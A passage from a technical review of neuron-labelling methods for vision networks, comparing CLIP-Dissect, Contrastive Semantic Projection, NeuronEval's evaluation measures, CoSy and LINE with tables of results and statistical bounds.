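| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 20,000 words | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | ImageNet class names | 0.990 | 0.975 |

The last two rows differ only in the list, yet the MPNet similarity nearly doubles. Most of the shortfall with common words therefore comes from the list rather than from CLIP or the score. A list of single words has no entry for "sea lion", for example. In the CLIP column, even Network Dissection gets 0.693, although Broden lacks the ImageNet class names, so a CLIP similarity of 0.7 does not indicate a good label.

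With the class names as the list, CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right name to 95.0% of the output units. Replacing its score with plain cosine similarity between the unit's activations and the table's values lowered this to 15.9% with the same images and list, probably because cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng tuned at least one of the scores they compared on these same output units, so the differences between the better scores may be less reliable.

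The gap between the two methods can also depend on the measure. In a ResNet-18 trained on Places, 267 of the 365 output units have a class name in Broden. Network Dissection gave the exact class name for 43.8% of these units and CLIP-Dissect for 58.1%, but their average MPNet similarities were much closer, at 0.670 and 0.702. If an exact match counts as 1 and the averages cover the same 267 units, CLIP-Dissect's wrong labels were further from the class name, with an average similarity of about 0.29, compared with 0.41 for Network Dissection.

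### Labels for hidden units

Kopf and colleagues object that exact-match tests cover only output units and fixed labels. For hidden units, Oikarinen and Weng had to rely on crowdworkers, who saw the 10 most activating images for each unit and rated CLIP-Dissect's labels 3.57 out of 5 on average. They rated random words from the list 2.61, so the labels are clearly better than chance, but the raters were lenient.

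In lower layers, CLIP-Dissect often names an object when the unit seems to detect something simpler. It labelled one unit "zebra" when the unit probably responds to stripes, and another "underwater" when "blue" would have been closer. The list included "stripes", which the method gave to other units, so a missing word doesn't explain the "zebra" label. Unlike Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect can't use the location of the activity to separate the stripes from the animal, because CLIP compares each word with the whole image.

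Because the labels are words, researchers can also measure how similar two units' labels are. Oikarinen and Weng compared the labels of units in the last hidden layer of the ResNet-50 with those of the output units they connect to. The correlation between a connection's weight and the similarity of the two labels, measured with MPNet, was 0.12 over all 2 million connections and 0.26 for the 50,000 with the highest weights. Strongly connected units therefore tend to have similar labels, but the correlation is weak.

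### Finding units by their labels

Some uses depend on the labels coming from a known list. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) studied CVCL, a model trained on video from the point of view of one child aged 6 to 25 months. The training data paired 600,285 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances addressed to the child. CVCL matches images with text as CLIP does, so it can recognize an object by name only if the name occurs in the transcripts. Ke and colleagues investigated whether its units had also learned to detect objects that nobody had named, such as rugs.

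They ran CLIP-Dissect with a list of 30,427 words, which combined the words in the transcripts, 30,000 common English words and the names of 200 object classes. To recognize a rug, they took the units labelled "rug" and kept the one with the highest similarity score. They then showed the network four images, one of which showed a rug, and chose the image that activated this unit most. Random guessing would pick the rug 25% of the time.

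| Network and method | Objects named in the speech | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL, matching images with text | 36.2% | – |
| CVCL, labelled units | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Same video without speech, labelled units | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| Trained on ImageNet, labelled units | 88.2% | 93.3% |

The result for other objects is good evidence that CVCL has units for things its transcripts never mention. The network trained without speech did about as well, so these units seem to come from the video alone.

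The increase from 36.2% to 79.5% is harder to interpret because the two methods may not have been tested on the same objects. The labelled units can only recognize classes whose names CLIP-Dissect gave to some unit, which are at most 31 of the classes in the transcripts. Ke and colleagues also used the object images in the probing dataset, which gives the labelled units a further advantage.

A label alone is weak evidence that a unit responds to an object, because CLIP-Dissect returns the closest word on its list even when no word fits. When Ke and colleagues randomized CVCL's weights, about 28% of the class names still appeared as labels, compared with slightly under 50% for the trained model. Classifying images tests whether the units actually respond to the objects.

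Because the labels come from a shared list, a program can find the relevant units in every network by searching for the exact word "rug".

### Adding generated labels to the list

A list can also include labels that nobody chose in advance. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) combines the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, with labels that a model generates from the units' images. It then uses an embedding score to pick one label from the combined list.

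Bouanani and colleagues' method is meant to correct a mistake that occurs when two things usually appear together. For example, one unit responds to spider webs, but almost all of its top images also contain a spider, so other methods label the unit "spider" or "garden spider". To separate the two, the method pairs each of the 30 most activating images with a contrastive image, which is the most similar image, according to CLIP, among those that activate the unit less than average.

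They use these pairs twice. First, InternVL3, a model that processes images and text, sees a grid of activating images and a grid of contrastive ones. It proposes three labels for what is present in the first but missing from the second. Then, when choosing from the list, the method removes what the paired images have in common. If a and b are the CLIP vectors of an activating image and its contrastive image, both of length 1, it computes

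v = a − γ(a·b)b,

where γ sets how much to remove. It adds up these vectors, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the label whose text vector has the highest inner product with the total.

In a simplified example, the first coordinate stands for "web" and the second for "spider". An activating image with both has the vector a = (0.6, 0.8), so "spider" scores higher than "web". The contrastive image shows only a spider, so b = (0, 1) and a·b = 0.8. With γ = 1, v = (0.6, 0), and "web" scores higher. With γ = 0.5, v = (0.6, 0.4), so "web" still scores higher, but half of the original spider component remains.

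Subtracting too much can remove the right concept. The contrastive images for an elephant unit showed other animals in similar surroundings, so full subtraction suppressed the animal and produced the label "elephant tree", which is a plant. Partial subtraction (γ = 0.5) produced "African elephant".

To test the labels, Bouanani and colleagues generated images from each one and measured the unit's average activation on them as a percentage of its highest activation on the probing images. Each row of the table covers 200 units. The first column uses only the class names, and the other two add labels that InternVL3 wrote from activating images alone or from both kinds of image. All results for Contrastive Semantic Projection use γ = 1.

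| Units and method | Class names only | Plus labels from activating images | Plus labels from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect | 31.1 | 36.4 | 38.9 |
| ResNet-50, Contrastive Semantic Projection | 34.4 | 39.1 | 41.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder, CLIP-Dissect | 53.2 | 55.8 | 57.8 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Contrastive Semantic Projection | 57.2 | 59.9 | 62.0 |

For the ResNet-50, adding generated labels to CLIP-Dissect improved the score by 7.8 points, compared with 3.3 for switching to the new method. For the sparse autoencoder, the two changes helped about equally. The gains were smaller for a ResNet-101 and for a second type of sparse autoencoder. The test gives higher scores to labels that activate the unit strongly, whether or not they describe everything it responds to. When Bouanani and colleagues used simulation instead, linear explanations scored highest and the gains from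 generated labels were small.

Even with the labels from both kinds of image, Contrastive Semantic Projection chose a generated label for only 95 of the 200 ResNet-50 units and kept an ImageNet-21k class name for the rest. Generated labels matter more when the original list is poor. In a test on skin images, where the list began with eight diagnoses, the method chose generated labels for 59 of 64 units.

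The skin images also show why γ matters. The activating and contrastive images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction (γ = 1) leaves a vector only √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28 times as long as the original, so it may also remove most of the useful information. With generated labels from both kinds of image, the simulation correlation was 0.216 for γ = 1 and 0.253 for γ = 0.5, compared with 0.229 for CLIP-Dissect.

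### What a finite list guarantees

A longer list is more likely to contain the right concept, but it also gives wrong concepts more chances to fit the probing images by luck. Yan and colleagues proved that the chosen concept scores at most 2r below the best one on the list, which shows how large this risk can be.

For accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the concept agree, the error for one concept follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. With n independent images, the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by r or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nr²). If the list C has |C| concepts, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most |C| times as large. Setting that chance to δ and solving for r gives

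r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n)).

The formula depends on the list's length only through a logarithm, so the result changes slowly as the list grows. The next table applies the formula with δ = 0.05. Its numbers do not appear in Yan and colleagues' paper. The last row counts all (10⁴)⁵ = 10²⁰ five-word strings from a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

| Candidates | r with 10,000 images | r with 500 images |
|---|---|---|
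| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.10 |
| 20,000 | 0.026 | 0.12 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.050 | 0.22 |

With 10,000 images, moving from a short list to all five-word strings only about doubles the error. The second column matters for IoU, which ignores images where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. If a unit is active on 5% of 10,000 images and the concept is rare, only about 500 images count. With that few images, the error of 0.10 is larger than many of the IoUs reported for Network Dissection, so the guarantee is almost uninformative for them. The bound for accuracy is tighter, but accuracy is easy to score well on, because a concept that is in none of the images agrees with this unit on 95% of them.

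The last row applies to free text only if every string has a fixed value for each image. Strings don't have fixed values until someone chooses a concept source, such as a particular version of SigLIP. If the source is a group of raters whose answers vary, the calculation doesn't apply without changes.

Even with a fixed source, only part of the theorem carries over. The measured accuracy of any five-word description would still be within r of its true accuracy. But the guarantee that the chosen description is within 2r of the best one requires scoring every candidate. CLIP-Dissect scores its whole list, while a language model writes only a few descriptions and leaves most of the 10²⁰ unscored. Bouanani and colleagues add labels that the model writes after seeing the units' images, so counting only the final list would understate how many labels could have been on it.

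Testing a finished description on new images avoids much of this difficulty because there is only one candidate. With 10,000 new images, r is about 0.014, no matter how many descriptions the model could have written. The score is reliable, but it doesn't show whether a better description exists.

In simulations by Yan and colleagues, the error in the kind of score CLIP-Dissect uses also shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of images, so four times as many images would roughly halve it. They didn't derive a formula for this kind of score.

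### Sets of likely labels

A single label doesn't show how close the runner-up was, so Yan and colleagues propose Bootstrap Explanation, which returns a set of labels. It starts with the most frequent label from the 100 resamples in their stability test and adds the next most frequent until the set covers at least 95 resamples. If a unit got "signage" 70 times, "slogan" 26 times and "poster" 4 times, the set would be "signage" and "slogan".

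This set could be written as a vector with two 1s. It means only that the data aren't enough to determine which single label is best, whereas the formula "signage OR slogan" means that the unit responds to both.

Yan and colleagues compared CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on three networks. The table gives the average share of runs that returned the most frequent label and the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of the runs.

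| Network | CLIP-Dissect: top label | CLIP-Dissect: set size | Network Dissection: top label | Network Dissection: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.11 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.93 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.61 | 27.8% | 6.99 |

Network Dissection's greater stability on the ResNet-50 doesn't hold for every network. On ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, Network Dissection's most frequent label appeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

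Yan and colleagues also give a formula for the probability that the set contains the right concept, but it is less convincing than the bound for a single label. The version in the main text and the one at the end of the proof swap p, the chance of an error in one run, with 1 − p. The proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images. It further assumes that the right concept is on the list and beats every other concept by a clear margin, which is unlikely if the list contains synonyms. A unit labeled "sofa" in half the runs and "couch" in the other half looks unstable, even though its meaning hasn't changed.

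## NeuronEval: scoring text and labels with the same measures

Researchers have scored Network Dissection's labels by IoU, MILAN's descriptions by their similarity to text written by people, and Describe-and-Dissect's by crowdworkers' ratings. These scales differ, so comparing an IoU of 0.06 with a rating of 3.9 doesn't show whether the label or the description is better. Oikarinen and colleagues developed NeuronEval, a framework that expresses most such evaluations in one formula. They then used it to test the scores themselves, because a score that doesn't separate correct explanations from vague ones is little help in comparing methods.

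### One formula for every format

NeuronEval needs two vectors with one entry per image. One contains the unit's activations, a, and the other is the explanation's presence vector, c. The score is

s = s_M(a, c),

where M is the measure, such as IoU or correlation. The wording of an explanation affects its score only through c, so a listed label and a sentence with the same presence vector always get the same score.

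Oikarinen and colleagues rewrite evaluations from 19 studies in this way. Three of them show how different the inputs can be:

| Evaluation | Source of c | One entry per | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection's labels | human labels | pixel | IoU |
| Ratings of Describe-and-Dissect | crowdworkers | image | roughly recall |
| Simulation of linear explanations | SigLIP | image | correlation |

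In the six-image example, human labels give the listed concept "pet" the presence vector (1,1,1,0,0,0), which matches the unit's activations. SigLIP can estimate the probability that the free-text description "an animal people keep at home" fits each image. If the estimates are (0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1), their correlation with the unit's activations is 0.99, compared with 1 for "pet". IoU requires a yes or no for each image, so the framework rounds the estimates to 0 or 1, and both explanations then score 1.

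Comparing a description with a "correct" text, as MILAN's developers did, doesn't fit the formula. Oikarinen and colleagues consider that approach unreliable because many units have no single correct description.

### Answers that are too broad or too narrow

Let A be the number of images on which the unit is active, C the number that contain the concept, and B the number for which both are true. Then

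- recall = B/A, the share of active images that contain the concept
- precision = B/C, the share of images with the concept on which the unit is active
- IoU = B/(A + C − B)

For the six images, A is 3:

| Explanation | B | C | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

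Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", although "animal" is too generic. Precision gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat", which are too specific. Of these three measures, only IoU ranks "pet" above the other labels. The F1 score, 2B/(A + C), always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU because it equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU).

Crowdworkers who see only a unit's most activating images provide just the data needed to calculate recall. Such studies are therefore cheap, but like recall, they favour broad explanations.

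The names of these measures vary between papers. The detection accuracy that Makinwa and colleagues proposed for logical formulas is precision applied to pixels. Yan and colleagues swap the meanings of "recall" and "precision" because they treat the unit as a classifier for the concept, rather than the concept as a prediction of the unit.

Other common measures use the activations or the concept probabilities without rounding them:

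- Correlation measures how closely the activations and the presence vector rise and fall together.
- AUC is the chance that a random active image has a higher concept probability than a random inactive one.
- Inverse AUC is the chance that the unit is more active on a random image with the concept than on one without it. INVERT and CoSy use this version and call it AUC.
- MAD, the mean activation difference, is the unit's average activation on images with the concept minus its average on the other images.
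- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes the precision and recall at every possible cut-off for the concept probability.

### Removing and adding labels

To test the measures, Oikarinen and colleagues take the concept that best describes a unit and deliberately damage its presence vector.

The missing-labels test changes each 1 in the vector to a 0 with probability one half, which resembles an explanation that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test changes random 0s to 1s until the number of 1s has roughly doubled, which resembles an explanation that is too general, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs. A sound measure should score the altered vector lower than the original in both tests.

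Each measure is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each test then records the share of units whose score falls by more than 0.001. A measure passes if this share is above 90% in both tests, for real units and for simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The table gives averages for the real units, which come from six settings with vision models and two with language models.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
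|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.66% | 0.00% |
| Precision | 45.73% | 99.81% |
| Accuracy | 23.79% | 70.37% |
| AUC | 94.96% | 59.18% |
| Inverse AUC | 52.81% | 99.99% |
| MAD | 59.81% | 99.34% |
| F1 | 93.68% | 99.82% |
| IoU | 93.62% | 99.81% |
| AUPRC | 95.61% | 99.46% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.45% | 99.26% |
| Correlation | 99.41% | 99.92% |

Of the 18 measures tested, only the last five in the table pass. Recall scores 0% because adding labels can never reduce the share of active images that have the concept. Precision scores 45.73%, close to half, because removing half the labels at random leaves the share of labelled images that activate the unit about the same, so that share rises for some units and falls for others.

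The pass mark applies to averages, so a measure can pass despite some weak results. For the output units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places, removing labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of units, and AUPRC for 84%. Correlation and cosine similarity are the only measures that stay above 90% in every setting. The tests on hidden units also favour IoU, because each unit's "best" concept was the one with the highest IoU.

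Random changes to labels might not resemble real mistakes in meaning, so Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced ImageNet concepts with broader and narrower ones from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The same five measures stayed above 90%. AUC detected broader concepts more often than random extra labels, but for only 52% of units.

Even a good measure can become unreliable depending on which images are used. Correlation falls to 60.26% on extra labels when half the images come from the unit's highest activations and half are random. F1 has a similar problem when a sample has equal numbers of active and inactive images. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 10,000 images, and a description fits those 100 and another 900. Its F1 is 200/1,100, or 0.18. In a sample of the 100 active images and 100 random inactive ones, the description fits only about 9 of the inactive images,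 so F1 rises to 0.96. Meissen and colleagues' F1 scores come from samples of this kind, so they may overrate broad descriptions.

### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Using the simulated units, Oikarinen and colleagues found that most of the failing measures work well for common concepts. The units' concepts appeared in as many as half of all images and as few as one in 10,000. The next table gives the scores for a perfect match in a dataset of 10,000 images after the labels are damaged.

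| Measure and damage | Concept in 1,000 images | Concept in 10 images |
|---|---|---|
| IoU, half the labels missing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inverse AUC, half the labels missing | 0.974 | 0.99975 |
| IoU, labels doubled | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy, labels doubled | 0.9 | 0.999 |

Doubling the labels of the rare concept adds 10 wrong ones, so half the labels are wrong. The other 9,980 images are still correctly labelled as lacking the concept, so accuracy hardly changes. Inverse AUC compares the images labelled with the concept to all the others. Removing 5 of the 10 labels puts 5 active images among 9,990 inactive ones, which makes almost no difference to the score. MAD fails in the same way. IoU avoids the problem because it ignores images with neither the concept nor any activity.

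Rare concepts are normal in this field. An ImageNet class appears in 0.1% of the images, and researchers often train sparse autoencoder features to activate only rarely. Inverse AUC passed both tests on bird photographs, where every concept tested was in at least 5% of the images, but for the output units of an ImageNet model it detected missing labels only 21% of the time.

Rare concepts also make some scores harder to estimate. For inverse AUC, Yan and colleagues give the error bound

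r = √(ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n)),

where ρ is the share of images with the concept. With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.06 if the concept is in 5% of images but 0.43 if it is in 0.1%. A random guess scores 0.5 and a perfect match 1, so an error of 0.43 makes the guarantee nearly useless. They point out that rare concepts are often fine-grained ones, which makes this a particular concern for detailed free-text descriptions.

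In their simulations, accuracy had the smallest estimation error, even for rare concepts, but it fails both label tests.

### Units with known concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units whose correct concept is known, such as output units that each represent a class. They scored every unit against every concept on a list, more than a million pairs in total according to their project page. A measure gets 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect pair, and random guessing gets close to 0.

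The table gives the average over ten settings, then the results for two of them. Both use an ImageNet model and human labels, but the second adds 400 units for broader classes and adds those classes' names to the list.

| Measure | Average | ImageNet classes | With broader classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.8765 | 0.9998 | 0.9399 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.8666 | 0.9998 | 0.9037 |
| AUPRC | 0.8406 | 0.9989 | 0.8839 |
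| F1 and IoU | 0.8140 | 0.9989 | 0.8759 |
| Precision | 0.8039 | 0.9989 | 0.8592 |
| AUC | 0.7652 | 0.9974 | 0.7139 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.7569 | 0.9415 | 0.8120 |
| MAD | 0.6952 | 0.9994 | 0.1866 |
| Recall | 0.6722 | 0.9989 | 0.0832 |

Correlation does best on average, which agrees with the label tests. The evidence for preferring IoU to precision is weaker, since their averages differ by only 0.01.

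Recall collapses in the last column because the list there includes broader classes, and recall can't separate the right answer from a more general one. This bias does no harm on the original list, because ImageNet's classes don't overlap and all have the same number of validation images, so no answer is broader than another.

Combining two biased measures can sometimes offset their biases, as F1 does with recall and precision. The harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC scored 0.8977 in the setting with broader classes, higher than either measure alone.

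### How a biased score can favour one format

Oikarinen and colleagues don't compare lists with free text, but their results suggest that the choice of score could bias such a comparison. A fixed list limits how specific an answer can be, while free text can always add a qualifier. A score that overrates narrow answers could therefore favour free text, and one that overrates broad answers could favour a list, even if neither format describes the units better. A small example can test this inference.

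Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show dogs, and 20 of those show dogs on grass. A concept list contains "dog" but nothing more specific, while a free-text method outputs "dog on grass". One unit is active on all 100 dog images, and another only on the 20 with dogs on grass.

| Unit is active on | Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all dogs | dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
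| all dogs | dog on grass | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| dogs on grass | dog | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| dogs on grass | dog on grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaged over the two units, free text scores 1 on precision and 0.6 on recall, while the list scores 0.6 on precision and 1 on recall. Each format is right about only one unit. IoU and correlation give the two formats equal averages, and on both measures the correct explanation scores higher for each unit.

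The example supports the inference only for a list with broad entries and a method that adds details. The entries in a list of dog breeds could be narrower than most free-text descriptions, and a language model can write something as general as "patterned items". The format affects the bias only by changing how broad the answers are. Reporting recall and precision together would show whether each method tends to give answers that are too broad or too narrow.

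Inverse AUC and MAD are still used to evaluate text. Zaigrajew and colleagues report both, and Bouanani and colleagues report inverse AUC and correlation. Both teams apply inverse AUC to generated images, which leave some labels missing from the presence vector. Inverse AUC has an advantage there because it barely changes when labels are missing, but it can still overrate an explanation that is too specific.

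### Where a good score can still mislead

A reliable measure must pass both label tests, but passing them is not enough. Cosine similarity passes both, yet it depends on the unit's average activation. Adding 1 to every activation in the six-image example gives (2,2,2,1,1,1), and the cosine similarity is then 0.89 for "pet" but 0.95 for "animal". The next layer could cancel this shift by adjusting a constant, so the shift carries no information about the concept.

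Oikarinen and colleagues made the same change to units trained to detect attributes of birds. Cosine similarity's score on the known-concept test fell from 0.8985 to 0.0443, while every other measure stayed the same. Correlation avoids the problem because it subtracts the average first. The paper's poster recommends correlation, AUPRC, F1 and IoU, and leaves out cosine similarity.

The formula also takes the presence vector as given. When SigLIP replaced human labels in the ImageNet setting with broader classes, correlation's score fell from 0.9399 to 0.7027. That drop is larger than the gap between correlation and precision with human labels, so the concept source can matter more than the choice between two reasonable measures. This problem affects free text more because free text seldom comes with human labels. SigLIP also scores each text separately, so it may give "dog on grass" a higher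 probability than "dog" for some images, even though anything that fits the longer phrase also fits the shorter one. In *Beyond Top Activations*, human raters and SigLIP ranked the methods in the same order, which is some reassurance.

The known-concept results come mostly from output units and others that researchers trained to represent a named concept. Hidden units may behave differently.

The framework leaves out explanations of how a unit affects the network's output, which Oikarinen and colleagues consider equally important. A correlation of 1 for "pet" would show that the unit responds to pets, but not whether raising its activation makes the network more likely to answer "dog", "cat" or "sofa".

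## CoSy and LINE: testing text with generated images

CoSy scores an explanation by generating images from its text with a text-to-image model. The score depends on how strongly the images activate the unit, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation fits each image in a probing dataset. Kopf and colleagues designed the test in 2024 to compare listed labels, logical formulas and free text on the same terms. LINE, a method from 2026, uses nearly the same test to search for explanations.

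### How CoSy scores an explanation

CoSy has three steps:

1. Put the explanation into a prompt, such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the text, and generate 50 images with Stable Diffusion XL.
2. Run these images through the network, along with control images from the validation set of the network's own training dataset. Average each channel's grid into one activation.
3. Compare the activations on the generated images with those on the control images.

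Kopf and colleagues make this comparison with inverse AUC, which they call AUC, and with MAD, which they divide by the standard deviation of the control activations. If the control activations have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, and the generated images have a mean activation of 2.5, the MAD is (2.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 4. AUC can't rise further once every generated image activates the unit more than every control image, but MAD can.

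### Checks on output units

The test only makes sense if a network responds to generated images much as it does to photographs. To check this, Kopf and colleagues generated images for 50 ImageNet classes and compared how strongly each class's output unit activated on them and on real photographs of that class. In all four networks, the median activation was higher for the generated images, but the difference was small compared with the variation between images.

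They then scored the correct class name for each of 50 output units, as well as a randomly chosen one:

| Network | AUC, true name | AUC, random name | MAD, true name | MAD, random name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The scores hardly depend on which images the generator produces. For six classes, changing the generator's random seed ten times gave an average AUC of 0.998, with a standard deviation below 0.001.

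However, telling a true name from a random one is easy because a random ImageNet class usually has nothing to do with the unit. Explanation methods, by contrast, tend to produce near misses, such as "poodle" for a unit that responds to all dogs. Passing the check therefore doesn't show that CoSy can choose between two plausible labels.

Another of their experiments suggests broad labels are a particular problem. They generated images for "ladybug", "pug" and the increasingly general terms above them in WordNet, up to "entity". The images for general terms were no more varied than those for specific ones. Fifty images of "animal" may therefore show only the few animals the generator produces most often, and the score would then reflect those animals instead of the whole category.

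### The 2024 ranking

Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to compare three methods on 50 units in the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. INVERT can build logical formulas, but they limited it to one concept, so it and CLIP-Dissect each picked a single entry from a list. MILAN wrote free text. The table gives AUC.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
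| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, Places | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has an advantage here because it chooses its labels by AUC. On MAD, CLIP-Dissect came first on five of the six networks.

MILAN scored close to chance. Kopf and colleagues think much of this is due to descriptions such as "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns", which a text-to-image model can't easily depict. They add that an explanation should be understandable to people. That is a fair complaint about "nothing", but "white areas" is clear to any reader and could correctly describe a unit. A low score can therefore mean that the description is wrong or that the generator can't draw it. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect the same difficulty in medical and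 satellite imaging, where good generators may not exist.

In a ResNet18, every method scored lower in layers closer to the input, more clearly on MAD than on AUC. MILAN and FALCON, which matches cropped image regions to captions from a large collection, had AUCs of around 0.5. Units in layers near the input tend to detect simple patterns, but the methods often named objects or other complex things. Here too, the test can't fully separate bad explanations from bad images, because it is hard to generate an image of only an edge or a texture.

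The 2024 ranking is now weak evidence about which methods are better. Both of its scores fail the missing-labels test, so they can overrate explanations that are too specific. Zaigrajew and colleagues also noticed that the CoSy experiments had added the names of the ImageNet and Places classes to the methods' usual lists. Without these names, the AUC on the ImageNet ResNet50 was 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.88 for INVERT, compared with 0.95 and 0.96 before. They tested different units, so the names may not explain the whole drop.

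MILAN is also a weak example of a free-text method. In the newer tests, Describe-and-Dissect, another free-text method, had an AUC of 0.85 on a ResNet18 trained on Places, higher than INVERT's 0.80.

### How LINE searches for a label

LINE combines a list with free text. It starts from the 1,000 ImageNet class names and lets a language model go beyond them:

1. Run 50 photographs of each class through the network. Put the five class names with the highest average activation on a scoreboard, along with five random ones, and score all ten on generated images.
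2. Show the scoreboard to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and have it propose a new concept of one to three words.
3. Generate five images of the concept with Stable Diffusion XL, varying the camera angle and lighting.
4. Add the concept to the scoreboard, with the unit's average activation on the five images as its score.
5. After ten such rounds, give the language model the three best concepts, have it name what they share, and score this summary in the same way.
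6. Return the concept with the highest score.

LINE's language model receives only words and numbers, not images. Its answers are free text in that they aren't limited to a fixed list, but they are shorter than the descriptions people wrote for MILAN. LINE is therefore more a test of whether new words help than of whether longer descriptions do.

Zaigrajew and colleagues trace the search for unit 1255 of a ResNet50 trained on Places:

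| Round | Concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | barbell | 0.62 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

The highest-scoring class name was "pool table". The language model proposed flat surfaces, which scored badly, and then "weightlifting", which scored far higher than anything on the starting list. Three of its ten proposals repeated entries already on the scoreboard.

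The search found a label that activates the unit more strongly, but it didn't show that "pool table" was wrong. Pool tables activate the unit more than dumbbells do, so the unit may respond to both pool tables and weightlifting, in which case the final label leaves one out. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE tends to follow the highest-scoring path and miss a unit's other concepts.

The search is also slow, mainly because of image generation. It took about 410 seconds per unit on the Places ResNet50. At that rate, labelling all 2,048 units in the layer would take almost ten days, whereas CLIP-Dissect takes minutes.

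### LINE's results on CoSy

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other methods on 100 units from each of six networks. The table again gives AUC.

| Network | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ResNet18, Places | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
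| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| DINOv3 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

LINE came first on every network. Describe-and-Dissect's scores on the last two networks, both vision transformers, are unreliable because of a bug in its cropping code.

On average, 25% of units (and up to 44%) received a final label that the language model had proposed and that was not on the starting list. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that relying only on a predefined vocabulary leads to suboptimal labels. But this also means that about three quarters of units kept an ImageNet class name, even though LINE could have replaced it.

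The share of new labels also depends on the starting list. When Zaigrajew and colleagues kept only a random tenth of the class names, the share rose to as much as 58%, while AUC fell by at most 0.06. A high share can therefore mean that the starting list was poor, and a longer or better-chosen one might have contained the missing labels.

### Whether the list is to blame

LINE differs from CLIP-Dissect and INVERT in both its vocabulary and the score it uses to choose labels. Its score is almost the same quantity that CoSy measures, since LINE and CoSy both give high scores to text whose generated images strongly activate the unit. We can separate the effects of vocabulary and score with a version of LINE that stops after the first step and returns the best class name on the scoreboard. This version uses a fixed vocabulary but keeps LINE's score.

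Zaigrajew and colleagues also report a correlation score from simulation with SigLIP, which uses real photographs instead of generated images. Their paper prints the correlations multiplied by ten, so a printed 0.81 is a correlation of 0.081. The table gives the actual values, averaged over the six networks.

| Method | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| INVERT, one concept | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
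| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |
| LINE, starting list only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| INVERT, up to three concepts | 0.88 | 0.051 |
| LINE, best three concepts joined by "AND" | 0.96 | 0.072 |

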